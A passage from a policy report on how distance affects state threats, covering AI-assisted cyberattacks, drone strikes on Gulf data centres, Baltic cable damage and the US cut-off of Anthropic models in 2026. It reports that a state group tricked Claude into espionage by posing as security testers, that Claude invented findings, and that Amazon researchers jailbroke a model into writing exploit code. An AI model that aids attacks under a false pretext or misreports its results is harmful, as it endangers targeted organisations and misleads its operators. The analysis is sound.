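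Missing cases can distort the recorded geography of cyberattacks in either direction. Countries with a free press and a large security industry disclose more attacks, which may be one reason the United States ranks as the most attacked state. An attack by one poor country on another is less likely to reach a database, so the regional share may be too low. But governments that steal files without being caught leave no record. The states best at avoiding detection are probably the largest powers, which also spy at the greatest distances, so the regional share may be too high.

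Attribution is biased towards blaming neighbours. Attackers can route an operation through computers in other countries and imitate another group's habits. When the technical evidence is weak, investigators ask who had a motive, and a neighbour with a border dispute is the obvious suspect. A database built on such judgements will link cyberattacks to border disputes partly because investigators assumed the link.

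The same problem affects the finding about democracies. Hunter and colleagues used known state-sponsored attacks from a tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Democracies may attack less often, or their attacks may be exposed less often, because Western firms do much of the investigating and may be slower to expose their own governments.

These weaknesses make the exact counts unreliable. They matter less for the basic point that distant states regularly attack each other, because a few wrong attributions could not explain so many American and British cases.

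### What AI makes cheaper

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI model Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators got the model to do this work by falsely presenting the campaign as legitimate security testing.

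The campaign relied mostly on freely available tools. The new element was how much skilled work a few people could delegate to Claude. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The price of such work has fallen quickly. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports NCSC figures from March 2026 for a simulated attack on a company network. The best AI model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The models performed worse in phases for which they had little training data, and defenders could detect their activity fairly easily.

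Those limits did not last long. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in another simulation. AISI then built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance, though a government with legal power over the developer might.

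The result also weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's reassurance in August that AI exploits existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet create access where basic security is sound. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

Of the five requirements, AI helps most with labour, which distance hardly affected even before AI. Its main effect is therefore to give a state more cyber strength everywhere. AI reduces the penalty of distance more directly when it translates documents, maps an unfamiliar organisation or picks out valuable files. The Chinese group used Claude for some of that sorting, which is most useful to an attacker from another culture.

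AI changes attackers' motives least. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) finds it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely that it will help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. By lowering the cost of an attack, though, AI can lead states to act on weaker motives. A government that would not assign ten experts to a minor dispute on another continent might spend a few hundred dollars on it. The number of distant attacks could therefore rise even if no state became more hostile.

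More attacks may not lead to more successful ones, because defenders also have AI. Lohn considers 18 arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and concludes that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature.

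### The distant leader or the rival next door?

If only the leading AI states, the United States and China, had these models, the new labour would mostly strengthen distant states, because most countries border neither. But developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them, including a hostile neighbour with no AI industry of its own.

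In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best American models of the time. One test used a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. In the other, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks.

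| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 to 7 |
| Browser flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models but ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was an easy target, with no active defenders, and the evaluators gave the model initial access. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects those models' full capabilities. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so other organisations can run Kimi K3 on their own computers.

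If attempts are cheap, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by repeating them. At a success rate of one in ten, Kimi K3 would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable closed models. At $50 a run, 22 attempts would cost $1,100, which any government can afford. But real attempts are not independent, because a noisy failure warns the defender. Repetition also doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all, such as gaining full control through the browser flaws.

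AISI found that the best open-weight models of early to mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A shorter delay can go together with a larger lead in capability if progress accelerates. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* carries a 2026 AISI estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the leaders were about 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable as the followers in 2025 and about 2 to 3.4 times as capable in 2026. The calculation is crude because the two estimates come from different measurements. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that the best closed models made in April.

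Kimi K3's one complete attack, in July, suggests that at least part of the jump is within reach. It was on the same simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, as AISI reported in April. Publishing the weights also makes safeguards hard to keep. AISI points out that anyone with a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and that a developer can't take back a release.

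Attackers are already using such models. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was finding software flaws at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) described what had changed since September. The agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools.

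None of the weaknesses involved was new, and the NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were still noisy. This suggests that ordinary attackers, who can be anywhere, are becoming faster and more persistent. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, similarly found researchers increasingly worried about cheap mid-range models while frontier models dominated the headlines.

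Anthropic could detect the Chinese campaign of 2025, ban the accounts and warn the victims because the attackers used Claude through its service. A state that attacks its neighbour with a closed American model gives an American company, and possibly Washington, a chance to see the attack. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't watch it or cut it off.

Even so, the best-equipped states keep an advantage. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states, with enough money, expertise and good training data, could fully exploit AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. An AI leader can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, while a small country may have the model's weights but lack the computers to run it at that scale.

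Countries that lead in AI do not necessarily use that advantage far from home. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a contractor that urges the US government to invest more in this field, and one reported case is weak evidence. But if the account is accurate, it fits the older pattern of states attacking within their own region.

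In the earlier example of two equally strong states, the neighbour could use 100 conventional units and 20 digital ones, and the distant state 40 and 20, so the neighbour was twice as dangerous. If AI multiplies the digital strength of both by five, the neighbour has 200 units and the distant state 140, which makes the neighbour only about 1.4 times as dangerous. If the neighbour has to rely on open-weight models and its digital strength only triples, it has 160 units and is still slightly ahead. If its digital strength only doubles, the two states are level. Open-weight models can therefore preserve some of the neighbour's lead, but proximity counts for less even when AI helps both sides equally.

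The advantage of the leader's better models also depends on the victim's defences. An older open-weight model may achieve little against a country that patches its software quickly and monitors its networks. Only states with the newest models and the most computing power may be able to get in, wherever they are. But the older model is often good enough against a country with outdated software and few security staff. A hostile neighbour can then do much of what an AI leader could do, and is more likely to have a reason to try.

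## How far do drones and autonomous weapons reach, and what can they hit?

Unlike malicious code, a drone has to carry fuel and explosives to its target, which limits its range. Technology has done much more to increase the distance between a drone and its pilot, who can sit on another continent, than the distance between its launch point and its target. People sometimes confuse the two distances and assume that remotely piloted drones can strike anywhere.

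### Pilots, links and fuel

American pilots in Nevada flew armed drones by satellite over Afghanistan, about 12,000 km away. The drones took off from airfields in Afghanistan, such as Kandahar. A second crew there usually handled take-off and landing, because commands sent by satellite arrive with a delay.

Remote control depends on a link that an enemy can jam, and autonomy makes a weapon less dependent on that link. The simplest autonomous weapons follow a planned route, as cruise missiles already did decades ago. Newer software can recognise a target in a camera image and steer the weapon towards it after the operator's signal is lost. Autonomy can also let one person supervise many drones, which helps a state that has computing power but few trained pilots.

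Better software adds very little range. A country that leads in AI might have drones that get lost less often and attack in larger groups than anyone else's, but they would still need fuel, a launch site within reach of the target, and a supply of replacements.

Three weapons in current use show how tight these limits are. A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers through video goggles. The FP-1 is a Ukrainian one-way drone, which explodes when it hits its target. The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American drone that drops bombs or fires missiles and then returns to base. The figures for the first-person-view drone are typical of the war in Ukraine. Those for the FP-1 were given by its maker, Fire Point, in 2025, and the Reaper's range and payload come from the US Air Force.

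| Weapon | Range | Payload | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg | $500 |
| FP-1 | 1,600 km | 60 kg | $55,000 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 1,850 km | 1,700 kg | $30 million |

The Reaper loses strength with distance almost exactly as in Boulding's model. A heavily armed Reaper can fly for roughly 14 hours and cruises at about 370 km/h. It can spend about 11 hours over a target 500 km from the runway, but only 4 hours over one 1,850 km away. Each additional 1,000 km reduces the time over the target by 5.4 hours, so a Reaper can't usefully patrol a country on the other side of an ocean unless somebody nearby provides an airfield.

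A one-way drone needs no fuel for a return trip, but it can be used only once. Twenty-eight FP-1s carry about as much as one fully loaded Reaper and together cost about $1.5 million. A Reaper has to complete about 20 fully loaded missions to match their purchase price per kilogram delivered, and more if the costs of its bombs, crew and airfield are included. Against an enemy with air defences, it may not last that long. In the spring of 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks.

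### Drones launched from inside Russia

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, well beyond the range of any drone Ukraine had. The SBU had spent about 18 months preparing. It smuggled the drones into Russia, hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, and had trucks carry the cabins close to the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and pilots used mobile phone networks to steer the drones the last few kilometres. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

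Remote control kept the pilots safe, but the drones still had to be smuggled in and trucked to the bases. Smuggling is probably easier for a neighbour, and the SBU could draw on many Ukrainians who speak Russian and know Russia, an advantage few distant states would have. Smuggling does not require a shared border, though. On 13 June 2025 Israel, which is about 900 km from Iran at the nearest point, attacked Iranian air defences and missile launchers partly with drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran.

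A distant great power could do the same with shipping containers if it had agents to collect them. But the operation would be hard to repeat, because the victim would start searching trucks and sheltering its aircraft. The attackers in Russia also had no way to bring up more drones once they had used the first 117, whereas an army on the border can send another hundred the next day.

### The longest strikes of 2026

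Ukraine has also made its drones fly much farther. On 9 September 2026 it hit a gas condensate plant in Novy Urengoy, in north-western Siberia. Hyatt (2026) reports in *New record set* that the Ukrainian military called this its deepest strike of the war and said the plant was 3,200 km from the border. The regional governor confirmed the attack. In July Ukraine had hit an oil refinery in Omsk, nearly 2,500 km away.

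Estimates of how far the drone travelled in the September strike differ. Fire Point said it flew more than 3,300 km, according to Teraz.sk's *Ukrajinský dron zasiahol ruskú oblasť 3000 kilometrov od hranice* (2026). *Ukraine Carried Out Its Deepest Drone Strike On Russia Ever* (Altman, 2026) gives the distance from the border as 1,700 miles, about 2,700 km. The straight-line distance on a map is close to Altman's figure, so the higher numbers may describe the drone's actual route.

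Even the lower figure is far beyond the 1,600 km that Fire Point gave for the FP-1 in 2025, and this time Ukraine didn't need smugglers or foreign bases. This is the clearest drone example of engineering reducing the effect of distance. However, a drone of a given size normally has to carry less explosive to make room for the extra fuel. A small warhead can start a large fire at a gas plant, but it would do little damage to a bunker.

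A range of 2,700 km is more than the distance from Moscow to London but only about a third of the distance from Moscow to Washington. From any one launch site, it covers about 4% of the earth's surface. Cheap drones of this kind therefore expose a whole region, including places deep inside a large country that used to be safe, but leave other continents out of reach. The strike on Novy Urengoy made Ukraine more dangerous to Russia, its neighbour, but not to a distant country such as Canada.

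Long-range drones have not replaced armies either. Novikov reports in *Ukraine launches long-range strikes on military and energy sites in Russia* that the war has stayed largely static because swarms of drones hinder advances, while both sides rely more on strikes far behind the front. The short-range drones that hinder advances cost a few hundred dollars each. They make it harder for an army to cross a border, which gives a small country some protection from a large neighbor.

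### Short flights across the Gulf

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. Its standard one-way drone, the Shahed, cruises at about 185 km/h. Dubai is roughly 150 km from the Iranian coast, so a Shahed launched from the coast can reach it in under an hour. The flight to Israel takes nearly five hours, mostly over countries where other air forces can shoot the drone down.

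Iran had tried the longer flight before, in April 2024, when it launched about 170 drones at Israel. The Israeli military reported that none of them entered Israeli territory. Distance was only part of the reason, because Israel has some of the best air defences in the world and the United States and others helped it that night. But the contrast with 2026 is consistent with slow drones being much less effective over long distances.

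The United States is about 10,000 km from Iran and overcame that distance with bases, ships and money. In December 2025 its Central Command announced that it had stationed a squadron of one-way drones, costing about $35,000 each, in the Middle East. A distant power can use cheap drones like these only if it has somewhere nearby to launch them, and bases that close are also within the enemy's range. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Iran has targeted Al Dhafra, an air base outside Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops.

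### What happened to the Gulf data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site. In a fuller statement on 2 March, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and said a drone strike close to a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it too. Some news reports count three direct hits. Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, considers it less clear that Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site.

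The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Inverarity (2026) writes in *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* that two payment firms reported disruption, and that mobile and telephone banking at Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank failed intermittently. Careem, a taxi and delivery company, fully restored its service within 48 hours.

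Iran went on to attack more sites. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports damage to an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month later. In July Iran struck two sites in Bahrain. The conflict monitor ACLED, cited by ICTbusiness, recorded strikes at Askar on 18 and 21 July and at Zallaq on 24 July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published pictures of the damage, and OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* notes that independent European satellite images supported them. The United States also attacked an Iranian data centre, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

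The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones (groups of one or more data centres, each group with its own power supply). Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's whole Bahrain region was still offline more than six months after the first attack. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

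Cloud companies spread their equipment over several zones so that one accident can't disable all of it. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of being lost to an accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. That calculation doesn't apply to drone strikes, because an attacker can target several zones together. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack of 1 March knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once. Keeping all copies in the UAE therefore protected a customer much less against an Iranian attack than against a fire.

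RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls the Iranian strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* traces physical attacks on digital infrastructure more broadly to Russia's strikes on Ukraine from 2022.

### Why Iran chose them

RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, perhaps to scare off investors, to hurt or learn about American military computing, or to disrupt daily life. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was using these particular buildings. After the July attacks, Iran said it had struck Amazon again because the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

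Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) attributes the attacks on data centres to earlier choices by the Gulf states and Washington. To get American AI chips, the main Emirati and Saudi AI companies had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei. Meanwhile, the US military used commercial cloud services in its operations against Iran. On this account, close digital ties with a distant AI leader gave a hostile neighbour a new reason to attack. That is plausible, but Iran already had a reason to attack because of the American air bases, and it also attacked refineries and tourist sites unrelated to computing.

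The UAE now seems to be planning for more attacks. It is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American companies and originally planned to put it on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, which cites six unnamed people, officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, may put some of it underground or inside mountains, and want air defences against missiles and drones. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned.

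Iran's attacks have not made the Gulf give up on AI. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that the attacks were meant to create hesitation and failed. Some hesitation is still visible. By mid-September, OpenAI had not signed a lease for the fifth of the campus it was expected to take, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware), although the war may not be the only reason.

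### Cables on the bed of the Baltic Sea

Undersea cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents, and several have failed in the Baltic Sea since 2023. On 17 and 18 November 2024 two data cables broke, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany. The *Yi Peng 3*, a Chinese cargo ship that had come from a Russian port, was suspected of breaking them. On 25 December the tanker *Eagle S*, carrying Russian oil, damaged a power cable and four data cables with its anchor in the Gulf of Finland. The power cable, Estlink 2, was out of service until June 2025.

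Nobody has proved in court that Russia ordered any of this. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the charges against the captain and two officers of the *Eagle S*, ruling that Finland lacked jurisdiction. Swedish prosecutors concluded that another ship, the *Vezhen*, had accidentally damaged a cable to Latvia in January 2025. Accidents with anchors and fishing gear cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults that occur worldwide each year. On 31 December 2025 Finnish police seized another ship, the *Fitburg*, which was sailing from St Petersburg, after a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn was damaged.

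The broken data cables caused far less trouble than the drones in the Gulf. Operators rerouted traffic, and a repair ship fixed the cable between Finland and Germany within about ten days. Countries with few cables are much more exposed. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, restoring the main island's connection took about five weeks.

A state can cut a cable without having a port nearby, because a merchant ship from any country can drag an anchor. Russia's advantage in the Baltic is that ships sail to and from its ports every day over cables in shallow water, so a dragged anchor looks like an accident. A distant state could hire a similar ship to cut the same cables, but a believable accident would be harder to arrange in deep water far from busy ports.

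### Are neighbours more dangerous as a result?

The Gulf attacks support the argument that a country gives every state within drone range new targets when it moves its banks, ministries and factories onto data centres. The attacker needs no AI industry of its own. Iran is far behind the United States in AI, yet it used slow, cheap drones to disable facilities belonging to the largest American cloud company. Iran could not have hit a data centre in Virginia with a Shahed drone.

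How much data centres add to the threat from a neighbour depends on what that neighbour could already hit. Iran had the Gulf states' refineries, airports and desalination plants within range long before they built AI campuses, and a desert city would suffer more from losing its water supply than its banking apps. Data centres therefore add to an existing danger for the UAE. The change could be larger for a country whose most valuable industry has moved from many scattered offices to a few large buildings near a hostile border.

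The target country can reduce the danger from its neighbour by keeping copies of its data abroad. Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds in 2022, and Estonia keeps a backup of important state records in Luxembourg. However, this can leave a country dependent on whoever legally controls the foreign servers. Computing power is harder to protect this way than data, which is cheap to copy. A country that loses thousands of AI chips has to buy or rent others, and spare capacity is scarce.

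The Baltic cables are weaker evidence that proximity matters. They have alternatives, ships from many countries can reach them, and any break could be an accident. A neighbour has more of an advantage in attacking data centres, because they stay in one place and the cheapest weapons that can destroy them must be launched from within a few thousand kilometres. A hostile state much farther away needs a base, a ship, smugglers or an expensive missile to do the same damage.

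## Can a distant state coerce others by cutting off cloud services and AI models?

A state that controls something others need can hurt them without attacking them, by stopping the supply. Russia could use natural gas to put pressure on countries at the end of its pipelines, most of them in Europe, but not on Brazil or Australia. Cloud services and AI models don't have this geographic limit. The US government has legal power over American companies, which can close an account in Canberra as fast as one in Ottawa. Distance therefore matters even less for this kind of coercion than it does for cyberattacks.

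### How a network gives one state power over others

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained how ordinary business decisions create this kind of power. Networks of finance, trade and data tend to grow around a few hubs because new users join the service that already has the most users, a central intermediary is cheaper than many small ones, and the busiest firms learn the most from their traffic. Companies build centralised networks to make money, and governments later find that the hubs are in their territory. Most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States.

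A state with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian service through which banks send each other payment messages, is an example of both effects. After 2001 the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union law.

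A state can cut others off from a hub only if the hub is on its territory and the state has laws and agencies that can force the company running it to obey. For this reason, Farrell and Newman expected in 2019 that the United States could watch internet traffic without its allies' consent but could not cut other countries off.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had argued that dependence in such networks is mutual and becomes less lopsided as new hubs appear. Farrell and Newman replied that the main networks had become more centralised, and that customers find it hard to leave a hub unless many others leave with them. They did not claim this about every market. A state cannot gain this kind of hold over customers through a commodity with many sellers and no shared infrastructure.

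Cloud services fit the theory well, because a customer's software, data and staff skills all come to depend on one provider's tools. AI models fit it less well. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to them because a handful of firms in one or two countries control access to the technology. But a ministry gains little when other ministries use the same model, and its programmers can often switch to another with modest changes to their code. Models give the AI leaders power mainly because good ones are scarce, so that power lasts only until another supplier has a model that is nearly as good.

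### American clouds and American law

Hospitals, banks and ministries have moved much of their email, records and payment systems to a few cloud companies. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29% of the world cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. In Europe the three together had about 70% and all European providers about 15%. China is the main exception, since Chinese companies run most of its clouds. A US cutoff of cloud services would therefore hurt friendly countries most and do rather little harm to China, the main US rival.

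Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, explains the American laws that the government can use to cut off customers or obtain data. The Treasury can impose sanctions that make it illegal for American firms to deal with a named person or organisation. The Commerce Department can use export controls to bar the supply of American technology by destination, use or the user's nationality. The authorities can use the CLOUD Act to obtain data that an American provider controls on servers abroad. Another law, Section 702, lets the government make providers secretly help it monitor foreigners in other countries. It lapsed in June 2026, but collection already approved under it continues into 2027.

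Keeping servers within its borders gives a state little protection against these powers. In February 2026 Charlie Maynard, a British member of parliament, asked Microsoft's Hugh Milward whether Britain should worry about how deeply the company was embedded in its government. Milward replied that Microsoft's British infrastructure "is not on wheels" and that the US government had an interest in continuing to export such services, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). His remark about wheels addresses the fear that Microsoft might leave Britain, but Washington might still give the company orders about a data centre in Cardiff, because Microsoft must obey American law.

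American providers now sell "sovereign clouds" to reduce this worry. Amazon has a separate European cloud run by EU residents, Google offers one that can operate with no outside connection, and Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop service. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but can't prevent it. Encryption protects stored data if only the customer has the key, but it helps less when a service has to read the data to work, as an AI model does.

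The best-known dispute over a cut-off concerns the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the Treasury put Khan on its sanctions list. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. He moved to a Swiss provider.

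heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, insisted the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC". Microsoft later told the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect Khan. According to Chavez, the company corrected that testimony as inaccurate after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

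By that account, a sanction against one man put at risk the email of a court in The Hague, more than 6,000 km from Washington. But the court did not give in. In July 2025 its judges refused an Israeli request to withdraw the warrant, and in October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

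Weaker targets may give in sooner. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble at home, so the American threat was probably not the only reason it gave up.

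### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. An official who pasted a confidential draft into Fable 5 would have left a copy that American authorities might be able to demand.

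Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, and Anthropic understood that the jailbreak was the reason. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

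Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans and businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms. Its other models stayed available. The programmer Simon Willison, who had set up a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute, got his last answer shortly before 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost that access within days of receiving the offer.

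Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, took a similar view. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

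Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to share information about misuse. Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer, because the first organisations to regain access were all American.

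Allied governments were alarmed. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Europe "must be able to act on its own terms", according to Euronews (2026). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament and former Meta employee, made a similar point in a debate reported by CEPA, a Washington think tank. At the G7 summit in France that week, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access to the most advanced American models.

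Distance made no difference to who lost access. Users in Canada, which borders the United States, and in Australia, across the Pacific, lost the same two models on the same evening.

### How much harm a cut-off does

The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks and probably did little lasting damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. A good substitute was also available at once, since the error message Willison received included an instruction to use Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8.

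A longer cut-off of a service that people had used for years would be much worse. Countries store oil in case supplies are interrupted, and most members of the International Energy Agency have to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Countries can't store up answers from an AI model that runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier keeps the model and produces each answer on request. Customers lose the service as soon as the supplier cuts them off.

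Suppose a cyber-defence team protects a country's hospitals and receives 1,000 security alerts a day. A foreign AI model checks R of them and people check the rest. The supplier cuts the team off for L days. The team needs T days to switch to another model, which can do a share q of the old model's work. The number of alerts that nobody checks is then

R × T + R × (1 − q) × (L − T)

The table applies this to a cut-off of 18 days, about as long as the one in June. The numbers are invented.

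| Alerts the foreign model checked each day | Days needed to switch | Share of its work the substitute can do | Share of all alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 800 | 14 | 90% | 64% |
| 800 | 1 | 50% | 42% |
| 200 | 14 | 90% | 16% |

In a short cut-off, a team that relies heavily on the model needs above all to switch quickly to a substitute. If the cut-off lasts a year, the quality of the substitute matters far more than the speed of the switch. Over that year, a team with a good substitute would miss about 8% of alerts if it switched in a day and 11% if it took two weeks, but with a poor substitute it would miss 40% even if it switched in a day. The formula does not include the distance to the supplier's country.

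Missed alerts are most dangerous if attackers know about the cut-off and can keep using AI themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a country could lose the best models for defence while its attackers carried on with open-weight models or misused ordinary commercial accounts. Washington's order was supposed to prevent cyberattacks, but another CEPA article argues that it hurt defenders.

Losing cloud services would usually do more harm than losing an AI model. A hospital that loses an AI model can go back to slower ways of working. If it loses the cloud service that holds its patient records, it may not know which drugs a patient is allergic to, and moving to another provider can take months even when copies of the data exist.

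### Was it a kill switch?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the events of June demonstrated a dependency that had until then been theoretical. Legal commentators they cite called the government's action the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of a model's parameters. Until then, foreigners' remote use of American software had generally not counted as an export. The government acted without published criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that one case is weak evidence, but they expect governments to reuse a tool once they know it works.

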